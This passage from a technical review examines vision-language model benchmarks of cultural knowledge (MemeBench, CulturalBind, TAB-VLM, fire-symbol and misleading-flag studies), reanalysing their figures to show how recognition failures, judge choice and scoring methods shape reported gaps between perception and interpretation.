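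Bias of this kind doesn't explain why Gemini-3.1-Pro comes first. Its rate of complete explanations is 20.3 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's when it is the judge, and still 17.6 points higher when GPT-5.1 is. The effect of its role in writing the checklists is harder to assess. A human supplied the content, but the model split it into items, and those items may favor facts that its own explanations would mention.

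The choice of judge matters much more for the size of the gap:

| Model | Gap, Gemini-3.1-Pro as judge | Gap, GPT-5.1 as judge | Gap, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 23.2 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.1 | 8.2 | 17.4 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.3 | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 34.7 | 21.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-5.1 is a far more lenient judge of Knowledge than the Gemini judge. It passes 85.7% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers, while the Gemini judge passes 70.3%, and 69.7% pass both. The Gemini judge therefore almost entirely determines the combined Knowledge score, and adding GPT-5.1 as a second judge gives little protection against self-preference.

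Every model still has a positive gap under either judge. The stricter scoring also agrees better with human graders, with a kappa on Knowledge of 0.82 for the combined judges, 0.79 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.75 for GPT-5.1. But these figures come from 150 answers, and the differences are small. With GPT-5.1 as the only judge, Kimi-K2.5's gap would be close to the 7.0 points measured for people, although the human gap might also shrink under a more lenient judge.

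## CulturalBind: when the model knows the fact but does not recognise the picture

A model that fails MemeBench's Knowledge checklist may never have learned the story behind the joke, or it may know the story and fail to connect it with the picture. One way to find out is to ask about the same thing by name. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* with CulturalBind, a benchmark released in October 2026. It covers 1,090 cultural concepts, such as dishes, instruments, animal breeds and festivals, with 3,216 photographs from 14 regions of the world.

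### The same fact by name and by picture

The nadaswaram is a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell. A question in CulturalBind can name it, as in "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?", or call it "this wind instrument" and include a photograph. The correct answer is the same, but in the second version the model has to recognise the instrument in the photograph and connect it to the fact. CulturalBind has 5,298 of these fact questions, which GPT-5.2 wrote from Wikipedia articles.

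Two other tasks are simpler. In the description task, the model gets only a concept's name and has to say what the concept is. In the recognition task, it gets only a photograph and has to name what it shows. Another model, Qwen3-32B, grades all the answers. On a sample of 150, its grades agreed closely with those of human graders (weighted kappa of 0.86).

GPT-5.2 described 90.5% of the concepts correctly but scored only 44.6% on recognising them. On the fact questions, it scored 67.7% when given the concept's name and 40.2% when given its picture. The table shows the same scores for several sizes of model from two open families; 4B means four billion parameters.

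| Model | Description | Recognition | Facts, by name | Facts, by picture | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 21.2% | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.8% | 38.2% | 43.1% | 26.8% | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 33.7% | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.7% | 34.9% | 39.3% | 24.3% | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 36.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 19.0 |
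| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 67.7% | 40.2% | 27.5 |

Larger models are much better at describing the concepts, but not much better at recognising them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, description improves by 28.6 points and recognition by 11.2. For Qwen3-VL, the improvements are 21.2 and 1.7 points. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone won't close the gap.

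The growing drop on fact questions is weaker evidence for this, because a model that scores higher when given the name can lose more points when a picture replaces it. The smallest Gemma 3 keeps 68% of its score with the picture and the largest keeps 65%, so the drop is nearly proportional to the original score. For Qwen3-VL, the share kept does fall with model size, from 74% to 60%.

### Only the fact questions are a matched pair

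GPT-5.2's description score is 46 points higher than its recognition score, but the two tasks differ in more than the use of a picture. Giving a rough definition of a named object is easier than producing an exact name. Many people could say what a bassoon is but couldn't name one in a photograph.

The grading widens the gap between describing a concept and recognising it. A description gets full marks if it captures the key definition, even with minor factual errors. Recognition answers get 0, 1 or 2 points, and "daisy" for a chamomile flower gets only 1. Many dishes also look alike, and food and drink make up almost 40% of the concepts. The models average 24.6% on recognising food and drink, compared with 46.6% for artefacts. Nikandrou and colleagues don't report how well people do.

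The fact questions keep the same wording, reference answer and grading scale, except that a phrase replaces the name. The picture could still be a distraction, so Nikandrou and colleagues also tested three models with both the name and the picture. Adding the picture raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Removing the name but keeping the picture then lowered accuracy by 10.6 points for Qwen3-VL 4B, 15.4 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 18.4 for Gemma 3 12B, so the missing name must be responsible for the drop.

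GPT-5.2's drop is harder to compare with the others because the researchers also used GPT-5.2 to filter the fact questions, removing those it could answer without the photograph. It would probably have got those questions right in both versions, so removing them lowers both of its scores, but it lowers the smaller score more and so widens the drop. If the filter removed a tenth of the questions, GPT-5.2's drop would have been about 25 points without it, instead of 27.5. The other models can still gain points by guessing the answers to questions that GPT-5.2 couldn't guess.

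The effect may be small. The researchers prompted GPT-5.2 to write up to five questions per concept, and an average of 4.86 remain, so the filter removed at most 3% unless they wrote replacements. Other studies avoid the problem. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, filtered the questions separately for each model they tested, and Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, removed every question that any of their models could answer without the image.

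### Knowing a concept and recognising it

Nikandrou and colleagues call textual and visual knowledge "largely decoupled" because the correlation between describing a concept and recognising it in a picture is weak, ranging from 0.16 to 0.37 across models. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest correlation, at 0.158, and GPT-5.2 has a correlation of 0.177.

These two models also know the most concepts, which by itself keeps the correlation low. When a model can describe nearly everything, its description score hardly varies, so it can't do much to predict recognition. Suppose that every answer is simply right or wrong, and that a model never recognises a concept it can't describe. If it can describe a share k of the concepts and recognise a share r, the correlation is

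√(r(1 − k) / (k(1 − r)))

For GPT-5.2, k is 0.905 and r is 0.446, so the correlation could be at most 0.29 even if recognition depended completely on knowledge. Partial credit changes this limit somewhat, but a correlation of 0.177 is clearly stronger than it looks.

GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% at recognising the concepts it could describe and 18.8% at recognising the rest. Every other model in the study also did better on the concepts it could describe, by 12 to 27 points. GPT-5.2's overall recognition score should fall between its scores for the two groups, since together they cover all the concepts, but it is 44.6%. The two analyses must score or average the answers differently, and the paper doesn't explain how.

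So knowledge and recognition are related, but knowledge is far from enough for recognition. The 18.8% shows that a correct description isn't strictly necessary either, although some of those cases may come from ambiguous names. A model fails the description task if it describes a different thing with the same name, but a photograph would show which thing is meant.

### How many errors begin with recognition?

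Recent reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, have a similar problem. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on questions about people, places and works shown in pictures. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers involved misidentifying what was pictured. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models got 84.9% of those questions right.

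Min and colleagues give the example of a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes. A model that describes the men and the dim room mislabels them as two doctors, but one that mentions the two keys beside one of the men and links them to Saint Peter, whose attribute is keys, identifies the apostles Peter and Paul. Inserting a clue like this into a model's reasoning, just before its first wrong guess, raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Inserting a further general description of the picture instead raised it by only 2.1 points.

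Recognition in CulturalBind is similar to what Panofsky called iconographic analysis, such as identifying a saint by his keys, because both require cultural knowledge. A model can accurately describe a long wooden instrument with a flaring bell without knowing that it is a nadaswaram, so a low recognition score doesn't necessarily mean that its visual perception is poor.

Vo and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their tests of four smaller models, the most common outcome was usually that the model recognised the subject but got the fact wrong even when the question named the subject. This happened on 37% to 64% of all questions, whereas recognition failed on only 6% to 26%. But their recognition test is much easier. The model has to say yes to the right name and no to three others chosen at random from the same broad type. It could pass by ruling out a few very different animals, without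 being able to produce the right name. The share of errors due to failed recognition therefore depends on what counts as recognising something.

### Answering without the name

If GPT-5.2 had to name the concept before it could recall a fact about it, and the two steps succeeded independently, its score on facts by picture would be the product of two other scores:

0.446 × 0.677 = 0.30

GPT-5.2 actually scored 0.40. One explanation is that the steps aren't independent. The concepts GPT-5.2 recognises are probably also the ones it knows most about, because recognition and knowledge both depend on how often a concept appears in its training data. With complete overlap, the score could reach 0.446, so 0.40 doesn't prove that the model ever answers without knowing the concept's name.

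The other explanation is that it sometimes does. A model that mistakes a nadaswaram for another South Indian instrument could still get the region right. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, mention a person in the uniform of the French national team, whose language a model can guess without knowing who it is. To make up the whole difference this way, GPT-5.2 would need to score only about 18% on the pictures it can't name:

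(0.402 − 0.302) / (1 − 0.446) = 0.18

Graded scoring makes all of this approximate. A recognition score of 44.6% could mean fully correct names for 44.6% of the pictures or half-correct names for 89%. If a half-correct name is enough to answer the fact question, 44.6% is not a true upper limit. Scoring the fact questions separately for pictures the model did and didn't name would settle this.

### Teaching a model the right name

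If a model cannot use its knowledge because it fails to recognise the picture, then correcting its recognition should let it answer questions about the facts. Nikandrou and colleagues tested this with knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a model to fix one error. For each of three models, Qwen3-VL 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B, they took about 800 to 870 photographs in which the model had failed to name the concept, and corrected these errors one at a time. After each edit, they asked the model to name the concept in the same photograph and in a different one, and then asked fact questions about the first photograph.

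The table shows the results of five methods for Gemma 3 12B.

| Method | Names the same photograph | Names another photograph | Facts, by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the link between the image encoder and the language model | 99.4% | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| Retrain part of the language model's last layer | 100.0% | 62.4% | 17.4% |
| MEND: a second network predicts the changes | 86.6% | 62.7% | 15.9% |
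| GRACE: a stored correction for near-identical inputs | 98.7% | 9.9% | 19.4% |
| IKE: worked examples in the prompt, no change to the model | 99.4% | 99.4% | 28.1% |

All five methods fix the original error in most cases, and some also work well on new photographs. But the highest fact score is 28.1%, from IKE, which also disrupts most of the model's answers to unrelated questions about pictures.

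Nikandrou and colleagues then compared a sample of answers from before and after editing. Across the three models, 98 of 1,305 answers to fact questions about the pictures changed from wrong to right, 75 changed from right to wrong, and the other 1,132 stayed the same. Supplying a name through web search also had a limited effect on MemeBench, but it did raise the Knowledge scores.

Since editing changed so little, the models must have scored about as well on these questions beforehand, when they couldn't name the concepts. For most methods, that score is between 12% and 21%. GPT-5.2 wasn't part of this experiment, but the 18% it would need on unnamed pictures is within this range. Answering correctly without the right name therefore seems fairly common.

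An important limitation of the experiment is that the models may have learned less about the concepts they fail to recognise, which would leave little knowledge for an edit to make accessible. Retraining only the link to the image encoder can't affect questions without images, so scores on those questions measure the unedited language model's knowledge. Without images, Gemma 3 12B scored 22.0% on questions about what the edited concepts look like, compared with 50.6% for the whole benchmark. Unless the grading was stricter in the editing experiment, the language model had never learned much of the missing knowledge. Asking the fact questions for the edited concepts only, with each concept named, would show how much an edit could have achieved.

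An edit also trains the model to give a certain answer when asked what the object is called, which may be narrower than teaching it to recognise the object. The correction still holds when that question is rephrased (94% of the time for Gemma 3 12B after retraining the last layer), but a question about weddings is not a request for the object's name.

### Does the name arrive too late?

Nikandrou and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on when a model retrieves facts. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and it retrieves facts about whatever the text names largely in the early ones. When the question contains the word "nadaswaram", the model can start retrieving facts about it immediately. When the question comes with a photograph instead, the model must first identify what the photograph shows, and by then the information may have passed the layers that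 hold the facts.

The idea comes from research on text-only models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined two-step questions, where the model has to identify one thing before it can look up another. Copying the result of the first step from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same problem in vision-language models. They tested each model only on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings that it had already named correctly. Accuracy on factual questions still fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when a picture replaced the name. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, it fell from 45.3% to 27.6%.

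To see when the model identifies a picture, the researchers gave it one picture and then swapped in the internal data from another at a chosen layer. When the swap came before about layer 20 of 32, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the second picture. After that, it named the first, because the identity had already passed to the part of the model that writes the answer. This change came around layer 17 in one related model and layer 24 in another. All three models had relatively few layers left for recalling a fact after identifying the picture.

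However, another of their results counts against a simple version of this theory. If lateness were the problem, accuracy should have dropped less for pictures that were identifiable from the data in the first five layers. In both models tested, it dropped slightly more for these than for the other pictures (18.2 points against 15.4, and 18.3 against 17.0). Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present early but not reach the rest of the model in time.

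In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence, but only for some models. They compared 14 vision-language models with text-only versions, again using only pictures the models could name. Eleven did worse with pictures. In three LLaVA models, the identity of the pictured subject became readable only in the middle to late layers. Copying data from the early layers of the text-only model into the vision-language model recovered 35% of the lost answers, compared with 16% when the data was copied to random positions.

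Gemma 3 12B was one of the exceptions. It scored 40% with names and 40% with pictures, and the identity was readable from the earliest layers. It is also one of the three models in the editing experiment, so late recognition is unlikely to explain its results there. The edits may still come too late. Retraining the last of Gemma's 48 layers can change the name it gives, but can't send that name back to the layers that retrieve facts. Retraining the link to the image encoder, which comes before all the layers, improved the fact scores more than retraining the last layer did, but only by 2 to 5 points.

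If the problem is timing, having the model write the name first should help, because it can then read the name as text. Venhoff and colleagues tried this by asking models to reason before answering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 28% to 43% with pictures, but only from 30% to 35% in its text-only version. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse.

A model can recognise a picture and know a fact about its subject, yet fail to connect the two. Ashok and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could name the picture and answer correctly when given both the name and the picture. Accuracy averaged 84.7% with the name alone and 42.1% with the picture alone. In the starkest case, models that could read a handwritten digit and add it to another number scored 98.7% when the digit was typed out and 31.3% when the question referred to "the digit in the image". The models in that study are now old, and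 the results of Min and colleagues suggest that for newer models, identifying the picture is the bigger obstacle.

### When a picture helps

Pictures can make cultural questions easier. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. One question asks where jelly is a common snack for preschool children. The text version names the snack, while the picture version shows it and replaces its name with "this snack". On average, the models scored 52.0% with text and 69.8% with pictures. GPT-4o improved from 63.4% to 92.0%.

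The pictures probably reveal part of the answer. An image generator made them from prompts such as "photo of jelly in West Java", which name the place the question asks for. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. It chose North Korea from the text and Greece, the correct answer, from the picture. A chessboard looks much the same everywhere, so unless this was a lucky guess, the clue must have been in the surroundings.

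Tan and colleagues compared the generated images with real photographs for 100 of the facts. Three models averaged 74.7% with the generated images and 76.3% with the photographs, so the generator didn't make the task unusually easy. But people chose the photographs to represent the same thing in the same place, so the photographs may contain the same kinds of clues as the generated images.

The models answered both the picture and text versions of a question correctly 42.2% of the time. They answered only the picture version correctly 27.6% of the time, and only the text version 9.8% of the time. So even when pictures help on average, models lose some of the knowledge they can use in text when they have to start from an image.

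BLEnD-Vis and CulturalBind differ mainly in what information the picture can provide. A photograph of a nadaswaram may well show where the instrument comes from, through the musicians' clothes or a temple in the background, but it doesn't show what the name means or when musicians began to play it. About 22% of CulturalBind's fact questions are about geography, and reporting the drop separately for those questions would show whether such clues make the gap look smaller than it is.

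## Error studies: misdated artefacts, fire imagery and mixed cultural cues

CulturalBind located failures by replacing a name in the question with a picture. Another method is to read the wrong answers and sort them by cause. It works on any benchmark and can catch mistakes that a keyword search like VULCA-Bench's would miss. But whoever sorts the answers has to infer each cause from what the model wrote, and the totals depend on which wrong answers are sampled.

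### Misdated Indian artefacts

*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studies cultural anachronism, the interpretation of an old object through materials, techniques or ideas from the wrong period, such as attributing ancient pottery to a method that appeared millennia later. Its benchmark, TAB-VLM, draws on 1,600 Indian artefacts, from prehistoric to modern, and has 100 questions for each of six tasks. The models see only the pictures. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the ten models, with 58.7%.

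To find out why models fail, the researchers took 16 wrong GPT-4o answers from each task and assigned each a single cause. The causes were missing knowledge (a wrong or absent historical fact), visual failure (misreading the picture, such as the texture of a material) and failed comparison (identifying each artefact correctly but getting their relative dates wrong). The last three columns show the study's percentages for each task as numbers of answers.

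| Task | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Missing knowledge | Visual failure | Failed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the materials that did not exist yet | 92.1% | 85.3% | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the artefact's period | 65.0% | 60.3% | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Pick the techniques that already existed | 56.0% | 49.8% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the one artefact of four from another period | 57.1% | 45.3% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
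| Find the three artefacts of five from the same period | 45.2% | 32.3% | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Put four artefacts in chronological order | 37.2% | 30.7% | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | | | 46 | 12 | 38 |

The study's headline figures conflict with the breakdown: 63% failed comparisons (60 answers), 29% missing knowledge (28) and 8% visual failures (8). Only 48 of the 96 answers come from tasks that compare artefacts, so at least 12 of the 60 failed comparisons would have to come from the other tasks, where the breakdown has one. The breakdown's totals are 40% failed comparisons, 48% missing knowledge and 13% visual failures, which makes missing knowledge the most common cause.

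Even a correct total would not show how often GPT-4o makes each kind of error. It gets about 15 of the 100 materials questions wrong, but about 69 of the 100 ordering questions. Taking 16 errors from each task gives a materials error almost five times the weight of an ordering error. To correct for this, we can weight each task by its number of wrong answers:

share of a cause = sum of (wrong answers in task × share of that cause in task) / all wrong answers

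This gives 53% failed comparisons, 36% missing knowledge and 11% visual failures. These rates apply only to TAB-VLM, where half the questions ask for a comparison. The three single-artefact tasks are a better guide for a museum that asks about one object at a time, and the same calculation for those tasks gives 89% missing knowledge.

The classification of errors is also doubtful. All 16 ordering errors are classed as failed comparisons, which implies that GPT-4o knew the period of every artefact in them. But it chose the right period only 60.3% of the time when given four options. At that rate, it would date four independent artefacts correctly only 13% of the time. It can misdate some artefacts and still order them correctly, because those in an ordering question are at least two periods apart, but misdating probably explains many of the wrong orders. Ranjan and colleagues describe models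 that judge weathered objects to be older. GPT-5.2, for instance, placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a worn sculpture from the much later Classical period, which looks more like a dating error than a failure to compare dates.

The researchers checked whether two people agreed on which answers were correct (kappa of 0.92), but they report no such check for the causes of errors. Their conclusion that the main bottleneck is comparing dates rather than cultural knowledge therefore needs a further test. Asking the models to date each artefact before putting them in order would show whether the dates were right.

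Ordering also has strict scoring, since one misplaced artefact makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4o's average Kendall's τ, which gives partial credit, was 0.62. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the model ordered about 81% of pairs correctly. The materials task is easier because its options can include plastic, which a model can rule out for almost any ancient object without seeing the image. The study did not test models without images.

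In a small comparison, GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on materials and 7.6 points higher on periods for 84 Western artefacts than for the Indian ones. The difference on materials is probably real (±8 points), but the one on periods could easily be chance (±14).

### Fire as a symbol

In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models interpret fire, which can be part of a celebration, a ritual or a disaster. A model has to use the rest of the picture to tell which. The researchers gave nine models 77 photographs: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western traditions and 10 of emergencies. The prompt always asked the model to identify "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image" and give a specific name and a general category.

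| Photographs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 60% | 100% | 84% |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| Guy Fawkes Night (Britain) | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Lewes Bonfire (England) | 0% | 70% | 31% |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 0% | 43% | 21% |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Huobajie, the Yi people's Torch Festival (China) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
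| Emergencies | 70% | 100% | 89% |

With each event weighted equally, the models averaged 44% on Western festivals and 8% on non-Western ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to "symbolic shortcuts", in which a model links a familiar symbol to its most common association and neglects the context. Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled Huobajie a "bonfire festival" because it detected a large bonfire at night with many people around it. It also labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, with the explanation that the fire resembled the bonfires people light on that occasion. The model detected the fire in both cases, but mistaking a wildfire for a celebration would be dangerous in a public-safety monitoring system.

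The wildfire answer is a convincing example of a shortcut, but the bonfire answer may not be, because "bonfire festival" is an accurate description that a careful person who had never heard of Huobajie might also give. The researchers could have separated shortcuts from missing knowledge by asking the models about the festival by name, as CulturalBind does.

The study also provides little evidence about how the models reasoned. The published prompt contains no request for an explanation, and the study labels its sample explanations "illustrative". Two evaluators agreed closely when sorting the responses (kappa of 0.87), but the study doesn't report how many responses contained a shortcut. In one sample, GPT-4o names Huobajie correctly, although its reported accuracy on that festival is 0%.

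Differences in how famous the festivals are explain the results at least as well as a divide between Western and non-Western festivals. Samhuinn is Scottish, and the models did as badly on it as on Sadeh. Some of the samples are tiny. Every model's score on Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of one third, which suggests that it was tested with about three photographs. Nobody measured how well people do on the same task, and many people would struggle to name a festival from a picture of a bonfire.

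The emergency images are a stress test, because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a prompt that presupposes a cultural event. Five of the nine models labelled at least one emergency as a festival, but on average the models did not follow the suggestion 89% of the time. A neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" would better show how often models make this mistake without a leading prompt.

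A model can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so accuracy on a famous festival doesn't show that the model recognised it. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B was uncertain, it tended to answer Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. It scored 80% on photographs of Burning Man, but a model that gave that answer for every photograph would score 100% on them.

### Flags and landmarks from the wrong country

Researchers can test what evidence a model uses by changing one part of a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* with 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They added a flag, a landmark or both from another country, by pasting a small picture into a corner or having an image generator place the object in a new scene. The models had to name the object and its country of origin,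 and the additions changed neither correct answer.

Accuracy fell by an average of 8.43 points with pasted cues and 17.34 with generated scenes. The table shows accuracy on the country of origin for five of the 14 model configurations. Each figure with a cue is an average across four ways of choosing the other country.

| Model | No added cue | Pasted landmark | Pasted flag | Generated scene with landmark | Generated scene with flag |
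|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, most thorough setting | 66.7% | 62.9% | 56.0% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.4% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 49.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 60.2% | 46.7% | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 53.8% | 51.6% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 39.5% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 8.4% |

The pasted flags are the best evidence because they leave the object unchanged. Clutter can't explain most of their effect, since a pasted landmark takes up a similar amount of space and does much less harm. The generated scenes are harder to interpret because the generator redraws the object and may alter it. The researchers rated a sample of these scenes 4.49 out of 5 for how natural the added cue looks, but that scale doesn't measure whether the dish is still recognisable.

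When models name the wrong country, they often name the one whose flag was pasted in. With a flag from the nearest country, 75.5% of the wrong countries GPT-5 named on its second most thorough setting matched the flag. That figure overstates the flag's influence, because neighbouring countries share dishes and a model might confuse them anyway. With a flag from the farthest country, where such confusion is unlikely, the share was still 33.3% for GPT-5 and 94.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

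*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 models on about 23,000 images of food and found a similar effect. Adding a street or landmark behind a dish lowered the models' accuracy in identifying its country of origin by about 14 points, which was about 13 points more than adding a second dish did. Across the mixed images, 15% of predictions changed to the country of the added food or background.

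### What the attention maps add

Irawan and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Their heat maps for Qwen3-VL-30B show strong attention to the added cues. In a picture of adobo with a Brazilian flag, the flag received far more attention than the food. Much of this attention came from a few parts of the prompt, including words about geography.

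The researchers then removed some of those words and told the model to judge by "the object itself, not from surrounding cues". In several examples, the model's attention moved back to the object and it answered correctly. In others the confusion remained, and in one case involving clothing, a correct answer became wrong.

They conclude that the shift in attention can directly explain the lower accuracy. The maps are consistent with that, but they are selected examples, and a model can attend to a flag without relying on it. The change in accuracy after adding a flag is more direct evidence. Gemini's written reasoning also refers to the flags. For one garment, Gemini inferred a West or Central African origin from the sleeves and embroidery, then leaned towards the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. It sometimes treated landmarks as unrelated to the object.

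### A correct label from the wrong evidence

The BLEnD-Vis results suggest that the surroundings in a picture can reveal the country. If a kimono appears in front of a Japanese temple, a model can identify the country from the temple alone, and a benchmark will count this as recognising the kimono.

Suppose a model recognises half the objects in a test and guesses the rest from the background, and that these guesses are right 60% of the time. It will score 80% on recognition:

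0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

If a model scores 80% on recognition and 50% on interpretation, the benchmark will report a gap of 30 points. If its recognition score would fall to 50% on plain backgrounds, the gap would disappear, provided that removing the background didn't also lower its interpretation score. It might, because a temple in the background is also a clue to what a ceremony means.

Irawan and colleagues add only misleading cues, so they don't measure how much ordinary benchmarks overstate recognition. Testing the same objects with the correct flag, a misleading flag and no flag would give an estimate. A perception score based on full descriptions is probably less vulnerable to such cues than one based on names or countries, since a background does little to help a model describe the pattern on a sleeve.

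### How reliable is basic perception?

The latest models still make mistakes on simple visual questions unrelated to culture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, 316 of them with images. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. People answered 90.8% of a subset correctly, and the five most reliable models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try.

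The researchers were more interested in consistency. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and a model passes a group only if it answers every version correctly four times. The same five models passed 85.8% of groups on average. On the visual groups, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated on particular questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 answers in a group right only about 70% of the time, but it passed 92.4% of groups. Asking the same question again would therefore rarely expose an error.

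Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The researchers only spot-checked the labels by hand.

Like TAB-VLM's percentages, the 73% depends on the sample. The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one of their trial models fail, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday pictures. The six least reliable models produced about two thirds of the wrong answers, so it mostly describes them. It doesn't conflict with TAB-VLM's low share of visual failures, because dating a sculpture requires far more knowledge than counting mugs.

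Two other benchmarks found weaknesses in basic perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports such weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. People solved 96.1% of 85 problems, while GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 10.6%. GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors did much better on Humanity's First Exam.

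More reasoning does little to improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of groups it passed rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation. The perception questions in cultural benchmarks mostly test naming and description, so a model could do well on them and still miscount the figures in a painting or misjudge where one is pointing.

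## How measurement choices change the size of a gap

Nine of the benchmarks covered so far give separate scores that we can treat as perception and interpretation. Their gaps range from −23 to 40 percentage points, where a positive gap means models do better on perception.

| Benchmark | Same images at both levels | Answers | Scorer | Human scores at both levels | Score gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
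| GD-VCR | Yes | Four options | Answer key | No | −1 (West) to 16 (Africa), one model |
| K-Viscuit | Yes | Four options | Answer key | No | −10 to 5 |
| TaiwanVQA | Yes | Four options | Answer key | No | 8 to 29 |
| ChinaHeritaQA | Mostly | Five options | Answer key | Yes | 12 to 31 for the best model, depending on question type |
| Tanawpamana | Rarely | Four options | Answer key | No | At most 3 or at least 24 for GPT-5.4-Mini, depending on the wrong options |
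| CultureVerse | Same concepts | Multiple choice | Answer key | No | −11 and −6 for GPT-4o |
| VULCA-Bench | Yes | Free text | Keyword search | Only with a different scorer | 31 to 40 |
| MemeBench | Yes | Free text | Two model judges | Yes | 15 to 29 |
| CulturalBind | No | Free text | Model judge | No | −23 to 2 |

CulturalBind defines the gap as a model's score for recognizing items from pictures minus its score for knowing facts about them when given their names. The companion study to VULCA-Bench is not included because its judge did not score perception separately.

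All nine benchmarks compare average scores on two sets of questions, but none shows that the two sets are equally hard. Only ChinaHeritaQA and MemeBench scored people at both levels in the same way as the models. The gap is positive for every model on both TaiwanVQA, which provides answer options, and MemeBench, which does not, so the answer format doesn't determine the gap's direction.

### Percentage points and log-odds

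The VULCA-Bench pilot tested five models on 336 artworks from seven traditions. Yu and colleagues report the gaps in percentage points. The last column converts them to log-odds. The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| Model | L1–L2 | L3–L5 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.2% | 58.1% | 31.1 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.6% | 54.3% | 31.3 | 1.61 |
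| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 | 1.75 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78.4% | 40.7% | 37.7 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 46.8% | 40.3 | 2.04 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro has the smallest gap in points but the second largest in log-odds, above GLM-4V-Flash:

Gemini-2.5-Pro: ln(89.2 / 10.8) − ln(58.1 / 41.9) = 2.11 − 0.33 = 1.78

GLM-4V-Flash: ln(78.4 / 21.6) − ln(40.7 / 59.3) = 1.29 − (−0.38) = 1.67

The order changes because log-odds give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Improving from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while improving from 89% to 99%, also a ten-point gain, removes ten elevenths of its failures.

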